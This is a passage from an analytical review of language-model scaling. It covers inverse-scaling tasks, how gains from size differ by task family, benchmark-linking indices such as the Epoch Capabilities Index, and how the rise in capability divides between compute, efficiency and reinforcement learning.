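3. Fit an S-curve from the three numbers to accuracy on the task of interest:

   accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + a)))

Within a family, the three numbers rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how much compute they need to reach the same values. The team could put all the families on one curve by comparing models on these numbers.

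Ruan's team tried this on four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier work had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curve to 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger models. Too many of the 47 already had nearly perfect scores on the arithmetic tasks, so for those the team lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute and left GSM8K out of the predictors. The forecasts followed the steep part of the curve closely and were much better than forecasts from compute alone. The team published its formulas in May 2024. By September it had checked them on 20 new models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and the forecasts held up.

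This is strong evidence that some gains seemed unpredictable only because there were about five models to compare, spread over several powers of ten in scale. The method still needs some weaker models that score slightly above chance, so it can't forecast an ability that no existing model shows. It predicts how well a model must do on other tests before it can do the task, which is easier than predicting from scratch when a model will be able to do it or how much compute that will take.

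### Tasks on which larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, tested the entries on several families of models trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a second or grand prize.

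In one winning task, Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence exactly. The prompt gives examples of sentences copied word for word, then a sentence with a small mistake, such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copy the mistake, while larger ones more often correct it and so fail the task. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more strongly what normal English looks like, and that this outweighs the instruction. The task is easy for people, who agreed with the official answer on every example checked.

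Other winning tasks contain an easier problem that a model can mistake for the real one. NeQA, for instance, inserts "not" into ordinary quiz questions, so a model that ignores the word and answers the original question gets it wrong. A very weak model guesses between the two options and is right about half the time, while a better one that knows the quiz answer but misses the "not" will do worse.

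Many of these declines did not continue. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM models, the largest of which used four to five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. Scores fell and then rose again on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and still fell on four. The team suggests that medium-sized models were good enough to do the distracting task, while the largest could ignore it and do the real one. They did not test this explanation directly.

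Scores can follow a U-shape without the model mastering the task. On Resisting Correction, the largest PaLM model still scored close to or below the smallest, and on NeQA even the best PaLM model scored near chance. Changing the prompt sometimes helped more than scaling. Adding one solved example made the four remaining declines flat or U-shaped, and when the example also included step-by-step reasoning, PaLM models of every size were almost perfect on the logic task Modus Tollens.

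Random variation between training runs can also make average scores dip as models grow. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

The 11 winners are about 11% of the submissions, but this is a poor guide to how often scores fall on ordinary tests, because entrants were looking for failures, could win at least $5,000 for a good one, and had to submit graphs of GPT-3 results with their task. The judges also considered importance and novelty, so some rejected tasks may have shown declines too. The contest is good evidence that larger models can reliably do worse on some simple tasks. Estimating how often this happens would require tasks chosen without regard to the result.

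### When longer reasoning lowers the score

Using more computation to answer a question usually helps a model, but it can also hurt. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models questions whose answer was always two, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. Between the description and the question, they inserted irrelevant program code or statements about probabilities.

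With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right on the version with irrelevant mathematics, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, while OpenAI's o3 was more stable. In their reasoning traces, models returned to the irrelevant details even after considering the simple answer.

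Longer reasoning is much more likely to have caused the decline in Claude Opus 4 than the one in DeepSeek R1. R1's scores fell when the researchers let it choose how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. A model that is already confused may write more, so the confusion could cause the length. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, R1 did not show the same fall, whereas Claude Opus 4 declined in both experiments.

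The tasks were again highly selected, because Gema and colleagues designed them to find failures after finding none on standard tests. As reasoning got longer, accuracy stayed high on GSM8K and three other arithmetic benchmarks, and it fell little on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. The tasks on which larger models do worse are therefore mostly different from those on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

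## Which kinds of task gain most from scale?

Larger models score higher on most tests, but the gain varies widely by subject. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), an early large study, compared the six models in DeepMind's Gopher family, which range from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. The gains from size were largest in reading comprehension and factual knowledge and smallest in mathematics and logic.

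Even the largest Gopher model scored near chance in abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, so the Gopher results couldn't show how steeply scores would rise at larger scales. They therefore don't establish that scale teaches a model facts but not reasoning. With later models, mathematics has become one of the subjects where scores have risen most. Much of that rise came from better training at a given scale, so the effects of size and training method need to be separated.

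### The best scores at a fixed amount of compute

Zhang and colleagues fitted S-curves to results from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. About 5,000 of the results came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in March 2025. The team also tested more than 2,000 other models, some released as late as March 2026. Most of the models are post-trained versions of a much smaller number of base models. More than 600 of the leaderboard models, for example, started from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, so they have the same pre-training compute but different post-training.

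Each curve marks an attainable limit, the score that only about 2% of models exceed at a given level of compute. The fitting method sets this limit by penalising the curve 49 times as heavily for passing below a model's score as for passing the same distance above it. Using the best score at each level of compute would have been riskier, because one unusual result could set the limit. One version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.83 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best version of the same base model scored 0.36. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but an isolated score like this could easily come from training on the test questions.

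These are the limits they estimated for 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute of GPT-3.

| Test | Task | Attainable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | 0.828 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks, chosen from BIG-Bench because they were hard | 0.700 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning questions with up to ten options | 0.563 |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | 0.539 |
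| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about long stories | 0.535 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions with four options | 0.424 |

The order is a poor guide to which tasks gain most from scale. Some of the differences come from guessing. Correcting for chance lowers the GPQA figure to 0.23 but leaves the MATH figure at 0.54, because on MATH the model has to write its own answer. More importantly, a high score does not imply a steep gain. Suppose two tests both have a limit of 0.70 at 10²⁴ FLOP, but at 10²³ the limit was 0.68 on the first and 0.40 on the second. The last tenfold increase in compute then added 2 points on the first test and 30 on the second.

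### Comparing the slopes

Zhang and colleagues report numerical slopes for only two tests, and these are slopes against parameter count instead of compute. In their model, the log-odds of the attainable score q, ln(q / (1 − q)), rise linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and both the slope and the intercept can change over time.

| | MATH Level 5 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for size, earliest models | 0.25 | 0.00 |
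| Slope for size, latest models | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Limit for a 13-billion-parameter model, earliest | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Limit for a 13-billion-parameter model, latest | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The slopes were nearly flat when the limits were close to the score expected from guessing, as in the Gopher family. Among the latest models, the slope for size is steeper in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro, yet the researchers conclude that MMLU-Pro is the test on which larger models keep their advantage. Both statements are correct, because the slope is in log-odds and a mathematics score of 0.94 has little room to rise. If the logarithm of size is natural, doubling a 13-billion-parameter model raises the limit by about 2 points on MATH and about 8 on MMLU-Pro. But the same doubling removes a larger share of the remaining errors in mathematics, about 40% compared with 17% on MMLU-Pro.

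For someone choosing a model, the 8 points probably matter more. But they aren't evidence that knowledge inherently responds more strongly to size, since part of the difference comes from the tests having different ceilings. The slopes also lack standard errors and come from models that many different teams trained in different ways. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their plots of the leaderboard by model size as a controlled scaling law.

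The table of slopes also shows how quickly an estimate for mathematics goes out of date. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The first table, which pools models of different dates, gives a mathematics limit of 0.54 at that compute, but the latest models of that size can reach 0.94.

### What post-training adds

Zhang and colleagues compared developers' official base models with the limit for post-trained models at equal compute, to see how much of each limit comes from pre-training. On MMLU-Pro, the base models were already close to the limit. They were far below it in mathematics and instruction following, where post-training added the most. Post-training added much less on BBH, GPQA and MuSR, and this pattern held across the whole range of compute.

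Some gap is inevitable, because the comparison is between an ordinary base model and the top few per cent of post-trained ones. But that selection applies to all six tests, so it can't explain why the gap is so much wider on two of them.

The scoring method might explain why post-training seemed to add little on four of the leaderboard's six tests. The leaderboard's software lets the model write out an answer only on MATH and IFEval. On the other four, it compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, so a model that has learned to reason at length can't do so. The result is therefore good evidence that post-training doesn't add much to what a model can answer immediately, but weaker evidence about what the same model could do on MMLU-Pro or GPQA if it could reason first.

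Base models' scores can also understate the benefit of size. On MuSR, larger models did better than smaller ones after post-training but had no clear advantage as base models. Base models trained with more compute quite often scored below those trained with less, while the upper limit of scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute.

Performance limits on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR stayed fairly stable over time, but the limit in mathematics rose. Among the newest models, the rise appeared mainly in those with high compute, with little sign of a general improvement in those with less. Better training methods therefore seem to have helped most in models that already had a lot of pre-training, so the gains from method and scale in mathematics are hard to separate completely.

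Two smaller analyses also suggest that scale improves performance on knowledge tests. Among closed frontier models whose compute is known or estimated, GPQA scores rose clearly with compute, while scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of a school mathematics competition showed no such pattern. On an older version of the leaderboard, most tests had saturated by the third of four periods, and only MMLU still showed a clear relation between compute and the attainable score. The other tests had become too easy or had leaked into training data, so their flat curves are weak evidence about the skills involved.

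### Separating the demands within a test

A benchmark's name is a rough guide to what it requires. GPQA needs scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, so a rise in its score could come from either. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these demands by rating each of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding what other people think and feel.

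The scales run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, and each step is meant to be a tenfold increase in difficulty for people. At level 3, for example, a group of 1,000 people should have a more than 95% chance of including someone who can answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the questions using written rubrics. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five human raters.

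Zhou and colleagues then estimated a model's ability on each scale in three steps.

1. For each level of the scale, keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. For natural science at level 4, this removes a question that needs level-5 logic.

2. Calculate the model's accuracy at each level and fit a falling S-curve through the results.

3. Take the area under the curve as the ability. This is usually about equal to the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

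The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, has an ability score of 4.3 in natural science, so it should get about half of the questions at that difficulty level right.

Separating reasoning from knowledge may help explain why a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 61.8% on the easier part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, but 59.1% on GPQA. GPQA requires less reasoning but more specialised knowledge, which a model of this size may lack.

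Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from three families, all old by 2026 standards. Five were Llama models without training in long reasoning. Four were Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from its much larger reasoning model, R1, by training them on R1's worked answers. The other six were OpenAI models, ranging from early base models to o1.

Ability on the knowledge scales mostly rose with model size. Models trained to write a chain of reasoning were clearly better at quantitative and logical reasoning. They were also better at picking out relevant information, even with only 7 billion parameters. More surprisingly, the advantage extended to social inference, perhaps because such questions require keeping track of what is true and what each person believes. Only about 300 questions tested this, and the researchers advise caution. The small distilled models were worse at reasoning about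 space and physical objects, so this ability may need both a large model and a chain of reasoning.

These comparisons are between finished models from different families, which also differ in their pre-training. The results are consistent with reasoning training causing the advantage, but training one base model in two ways would isolate its effect better.

### Smaller gains between the largest models

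Size brought less at the top of each family. The overall accuracies give a rough picture.

| Family | Parameters | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1 billion | 21.6% |
| Llama | 3 billion | 37.8% |
| Llama | 11 billion | 46.3% |
| Llama | 90 billion | 64.5% |
| Llama | 405 billion | 68.3% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 35.3% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.8% |
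| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 74.8% |

Doubling the distilled model from 7 to 14 billion parameters added 14.3 points, but more than doubling it again added only 5.0. The last increase in Llama's size multiplied its parameters by 4.5 and added 3.8 points. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model beat the largest Llama overall with less than a tenth of its parameters, although the large models still scored higher on knowledge.

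A test's ceiling can produce this slowdown by itself, so Zhou and colleagues' supplement plots ability, which has no fixed maximum, against model size on all 18 scales. The last gain in ability was still small on nearly every scale in both model families.

This makes the ceiling a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out. The questions stop at a level labelled "5 and above", few are very hard, and the best models still get many of the hardest right. Those models' ability estimates are partly extrapolated, so the method may miss improvements at the top. This problem is more serious for the distilled models than for the Llama family, which has lower abilities on many scales. The Llama comparison is weaker for another reason: its largest model belongs to an earlier release than the other four. The evidence for diminishing returns is only suggestive, because it comes from one final increase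 in size in each of two families.

### Why knowledge would depend on size

Knowledge probably increases with model size because facts take up space. A model can multiply two numbers using a general procedure, but it has to store a person's date of birth in its parameters during training, and a finite number of parameters can hold only so many facts.

In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured this capacity in part of their series *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models on biographies of invented people. Because they had generated the facts themselves, they knew how many bits of information the text contained. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely answers. Models of different sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit per parameter with 100 exposures.

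In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They used random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model could reproduce them only by memorising them. The two figures needn't agree, because storing a raw sequence is a different task from learning a fact from ordinary sentences. Both studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

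At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits. A date within a known 200-year span is one of about 73,000 possibilities, so storing it would take about 16 bits, or the capacity of eight parameters. Doubling the number of parameters would double the number of such facts the model could hold.

Doubling a model's capacity to store facts won't double its test scores. Models learn common facts first because those appear most often in the training text, so the extra capacity goes increasingly to rare facts, which few test questions cover. A larger model trained on the same text may also leave some of that capacity unused, because learning a fact depends on how many times the model is exposed to it.

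The need to store facts may also explain why longer reasoning helps less with knowledge. Reasoning can combine stored facts or help the model recall one, but it can't supply a fact the model never stored. However, the storage measurements come from artificial text and mostly from small models, and no one has shown that lack of space limits a frontier model's score on a test like MMLU-Pro.

### Grammar and survey answers

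Size can also help with tasks that don't depend mainly on recall and where longer reasoning adds nothing, such as judging grammar. *QFrBLiMP*, a 2025 test of Quebec French, pairs each grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one that differs in a small detail. Larger models were better at telling them apart. Tests of this design usually count an answer as correct if the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The model writes nothing, so it has no chance to reason for longer.

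Predicting how people will answer a survey is a better test of longer reasoning, because the model does have a chance to use it. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers on subjects including political opinions, moral dilemmas and economic choices. The model has to predict what share of a group chose each option. Its score is, in essence,

S = 100 × (1 − d(P, Q) / d(P, U))

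P is the true distribution of answers, Q is the model's prediction, and U gives every option an equal share. The distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Suppose 70% of people said yes and 30% said no. An equal split is 0.20 away from the truth. A model that predicts 60% and 40% is 0.10 away, so it scores 50. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one worse than the equal split scores below zero. The denominator is zero when people are evenly split, so for the published scores Hu and colleagues replaced it with its average over the dataset.

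They tested 45 models. In the four families that came in several sizes, scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each equal gain required multiplying the parameter count by about the same factor. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

More computation at the time of answering made almost no difference in four comparisons.

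| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.89 | 33.16 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning makes the model's predictions too rational, while the people it is predicting often answered on instinct. They didn't test this explanation. Claude was also limited to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, so the result doesn't show what much longer reasoning would do.

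Across 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses examples of good answers, improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as opinions became more divided, and the base models did better on the most divided questions. Post-training tends to make a model concentrate on one good answer, which hurts its predictions when people disagree. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the base models' predictions came from their token probabilities, while the tuned models were asked to state percentages.

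In a smaller comparison of eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro scores and at 0.48 with competition mathematics scores. This fits the idea that predicting people's answers draws on broad knowledge of the world. But eight models are too few to establish this difference, since a correlation of 0.48 in a sample that small is compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a strong positive one.

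### Gains by task family

| Task family | Gain from size | Gain from post-training or longer reasoning | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and specialist knowledge | Large, with smaller steps between the largest models | Small when the model answers at once; less certain when it can reason first | Fairly strong: Zhang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues agree, and storage offers a mechanism |
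| Mathematics | Almost none while scores are near chance, then steep; few points left near the ceiling | Very large, and still rising with newer models | Strong for post-training, moderate for size |
| Other reasoning | Positive, sometimes visible only after post-training | Small on leaderboard tests without written reasoning, larger on the ability scales | Moderate, because the two methods differ |
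| Instruction following | Positive, but without a published slope to compare | Large | Moderate |
| Social inference | Unclear | Apparently large | Weak: about 300 questions |
| Grammatical judgement | Positive | None from longer reasoning | Limited: one test of one variety of French |
| Predicting survey answers | Steady with the logarithm of size | None from longer reasoning; instruction tuning helps on agreed questions and hurts on divided ones | Moderate for size, limited for reasoning |

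## How much of the rise in the best scores since 2020 is due to scale?

The best models of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in much more than size. Their developers also changed the training text, added reinforcement learning, let the models reason at length before answering, and built software around them to manage tools and memory. To estimate how much scale and each of these other changes contributed, we would first have to measure the total rise in performance. No single test can do that, because today's models all score near the maximum on many of the tests that GPT-3 found hard, and GPT-3 would score about zero on the tests that still separate them.

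### Putting many tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 tests into a single scale. The team, from the research organisation Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. α is large when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a model that can answer one of them can soon answer most of them.

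The team collected 1,324 scores from 179 models and used a program to find the values of C, D and α that best reproduced them. GPT-3 and a 2026 model may have no test in common, but models from the years between took both older and newer tests, so their scores make it possible to place all the models on one scale. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the team fixed them by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

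GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. The table shows the formula's predicted scores on WinoGrande and on two invented tests that each have a slope of 4.

| Model | Capability | WinoGrande (difficulty 0) | Invented test (difficulty 2) | Invented test (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 17% | 0.4% |
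| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 59% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 93% | 93% | 20% |

From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, the score rises by 4 points on WinoGrande, 34 on the second test and 17 on the third, although the gain in capability is the same in all three columns. Looking only at WinoGrande would suggest that progress had nearly stopped.

The calculation uses no dates or compute figures, so the steady rise it finds over time is not built into the method. Its main weakness is that it assumes one number can describe a model. Claude models, for example, do better on the programming test SWE-bench Verified than that number predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The fit is still fairly good on average. The newest tests probably look harder than they are, because few models have scored well on them so far.

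### How far the best models have risen

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the Rosetta scale is about 24 index points. Epoch also publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each test, and notes that a steep curve suggests the test will saturate quickly.

| Model | Release | Index |
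|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The value for Fable comes from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which puts Astra at 169. Epoch had just changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. *AI #195*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable on the index later in November.

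From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the record score on the index rose by 41 points in three and a half years. Epoch AI estimates that the pace roughly doubled, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. The index goes back only to December 2021, and its values from before 2023 are very uncertain.

To test how easily noise could look like an acceleration, Ho and colleagues ran their method on artificial data in which progress never sped up. It detected a speed-up in 38% of cases on average. The 2024 acceleration would therefore be weak evidence on its own, but a different kind of measurement also shows one. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI reports that growth in that length sped up by 40% in October 2024.

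### Dividing the rise between compute and efficiency

Epoch estimates that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers have also improved algorithmic efficiency, reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a 2025 model needs only a third of the compute that a 2024 model needed to reach the same capability, efficiency has tripled in a year.

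Ho and colleagues estimated this growth in two steps.

1. Find out how much capability compute buys when the recipe stays the same. The team used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes, and fitted

   C = k × ln F + b

   where F is training compute and b represents the quality of the recipe. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, or 9 points on the index.

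2. Use this k to calculate b for the other models, and measure how fast b rises among the most capable ones. It rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

The central estimate is therefore a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, with a range from 1 to 50. In 2024, an earlier Epoch team led by Anson Ho and Tamay Besiroglu estimated about threefold a year. They measured the compute needed to reach a given loss, so their figure excludes any gains made after pre-training. In 2025, Aaron Scher estimated 16- to 60-fold a year from the least compute any model needed to match a capability that others had already reached. Small models can match larger ones partly by learning from their answers, so his rate probably overstates developers' efficiency gains at the frontier.

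In the formula, capability rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. The two contributions therefore add up as logarithms. With fivefold growth in compute and sixfold growth in efficiency, compute's share is

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 6) = 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.79) = 47%

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Compute's share of the rise |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 59% |
| 6 times | 47% |
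| 16 times | 37% |
| 60 times | 28% |

These shares are less exact than they look. The efficiency figure in the second row is a residual, because b includes every improvement that training compute doesn't explain: better algorithms, better data, reinforcement learning, practice on tasks like those in the tests, and longer reasoning when answering. The residual also depends heavily on k. The third generation of Llama gives a k of 0.12, which implies a 20-fold yearly gain in efficiency, while the second gives 0.20, which implies a fourfold gain. Ho and colleagues doubt the third generation's figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

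A deeper problem is that compute and efficiency may not be separable at all. The formula assumes that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every size. Ho and colleagues warn that the saving might be greater at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, and they didn't have enough data to check. Suppose that it is, and take these invented capabilities:

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1.0 | 1.1 |
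| Large model | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The total rise is 0.9. Scale accounts for 0.3 of it (33%) if a developer enlarges the model before changing the recipe, and 0.8 (89%) if the recipe changes first. Both figures are correct. They differ because most of the gain comes from having the new recipe and the large model together, and that part can't be assigned to either one alone. Something similar may have happened in mathematics, where the score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising and the recent gains appeared mainly in models with a lot of compute.

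The fivefold annual growth in compute is also hard to verify, because Epoch AI has far less information about compute for closed models, especially recent ones, than for open models. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026. Six years of fivefold annual growth from GPT-3 would have led to about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or roughly fifty times as much. This makes it doubtful that compute for a typical leading model has grown at that rate. It doesn't refute the trend for the largest training runs, because the strongest models may not be among those that used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

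The supply of chips also makes fivefold growth harder to sustain. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. If the largest training runs continue to grow fivefold a year, they will have to use a growing share of the new chips or run for longer.

### Higher scores at the same pre-training loss

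A model's loss after pre-training can also help show how much of the rise came from pre-training and how much from later stages. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. If two models have the same loss but very different scores, the difference probably arose after pre-training. Jared Kaplan was the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

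OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in November 2026, measured on its own program code. Anthropic then compared them with scores on its internal version of the Epoch index. These are some of the figures that IT之家 reports:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability (Anthropic's version of the index) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
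| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Capability rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than any of the others but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The pattern is similar but smaller at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with almost the same loss.

This is the best public evidence that pre-training contributed little to OpenAI's progress between 2024 and early 2025, although it isn't a controlled experiment, because the models may differ in other ways that don't show up in their loss on program code. It is also a reason to distrust estimates that relate capability to training compute alone.

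### Reinforcement learning and time to think

The models o1 and o3 differ from GPT-4o mainly in having had a large amount of reinforcement learning on problems whose final answers a program can check. This training favours attempts that succeed, so nobody has to show the model how to solve a problem. Attempts succeed more often when the model checks its work or abandons a bad approach, so over many rounds it does both more often. Its answers also get longer, which uses more inference-time compute.

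OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024 with two graphs of its accuracy on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. Accuracy rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one graph and with the compute used to answer in the other. In both, each further gain of the same size required multiplying the compute. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 exam, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem.

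Giving o1 more attempts at each problem helped much less than the change from GPT-4o to o1, which added 62 points. o1 solved 83% of the problems when it made 64 attempts at each and gave its most common answer, and 93% when a separate scoring model chose among 1,000 attempts. Even the second method gained only 19 points over a single attempt, partly because few unsolved problems remained.

Newer measurements cover much longer periods of work. ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, gave five models 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and formal mathematics, and let them work for at least 12 hours on each. The models could run their own tests and submit drafts for marking as they went. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed an S-curve in the logarithm of time:

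S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the score the model would eventually approach, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets the steepness. In an invented example, S_max is 60, t_mid is 2 hours and β is 1.

| Working time | Score (invented example) |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 |
| 2 hours | 30 |
| 4 hours | 40 |
| 8 hours | 48 |
| 16 hours | 53 |
| 32 hours | 56 |

The first doubling of time adds 10 points and the last adds 3, although the last also costs 16 more hours.

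The real curves were regular enough to forecast. ByteDance Seed fitted curves to data from the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below one point. The same shape fitted runs of up to 72 hours, though only for two models on 18 tasks. Other S-curves fitted almost as well, so the exact formula matters less than the flattening. The curves are smooth only on average. On single tasks, the models got stuck for hours, jumped ahead or got worse. Working time is also only a rough stand-in for computation. It includes time spent waiting for programs to run, and the models learned from feedback on their drafts, which they would not have got just by thinking for longer.

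Newer models can score higher in less time. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The times come from simulations by OpenAI, which has an interest in the result. If the times are right, the gain came from improvements in the model or the software around it, not from longer answering time.

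### When the gains arrived

The timing of the acceleration also points to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the record on the Epoch index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, while non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year. The gap somewhat exaggerates the effect of reasoning, because developers have since put most of their effort into reasoning models.

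A 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, breaks down the record of scores by company. OpenAI's models alone accounted for the acceleration in 2024. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor, about two, only in late 2025. If steady growth in compute had caused both accelerations, they would probably have happened at about the same time. The delay fits better with one company adopting a method on a large scale before the other. The data for each company are sparse, though, and others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems that help write its code.

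OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model to date and GPT-5 six months later. Epoch's analysts concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute in total, because OpenAI could improve a smaller model faster with reinforcement learning than it could train another very large one. Yet GPT-5 is 0.56 units higher on the Rosetta scale, about as much as the record usually rises in a year. With the old recipe, that gain would have required about 28 times as much compute at the average Llama slope, or 16 to 106 times as much depending on which of the three individual slopes is used. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model, so the comparison rests on Epoch's estimate, but training compute would still not explain most of the gap if that estimate were moderately wrong.

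Pre-training still matters. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Some of the strongest results came after that drop. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

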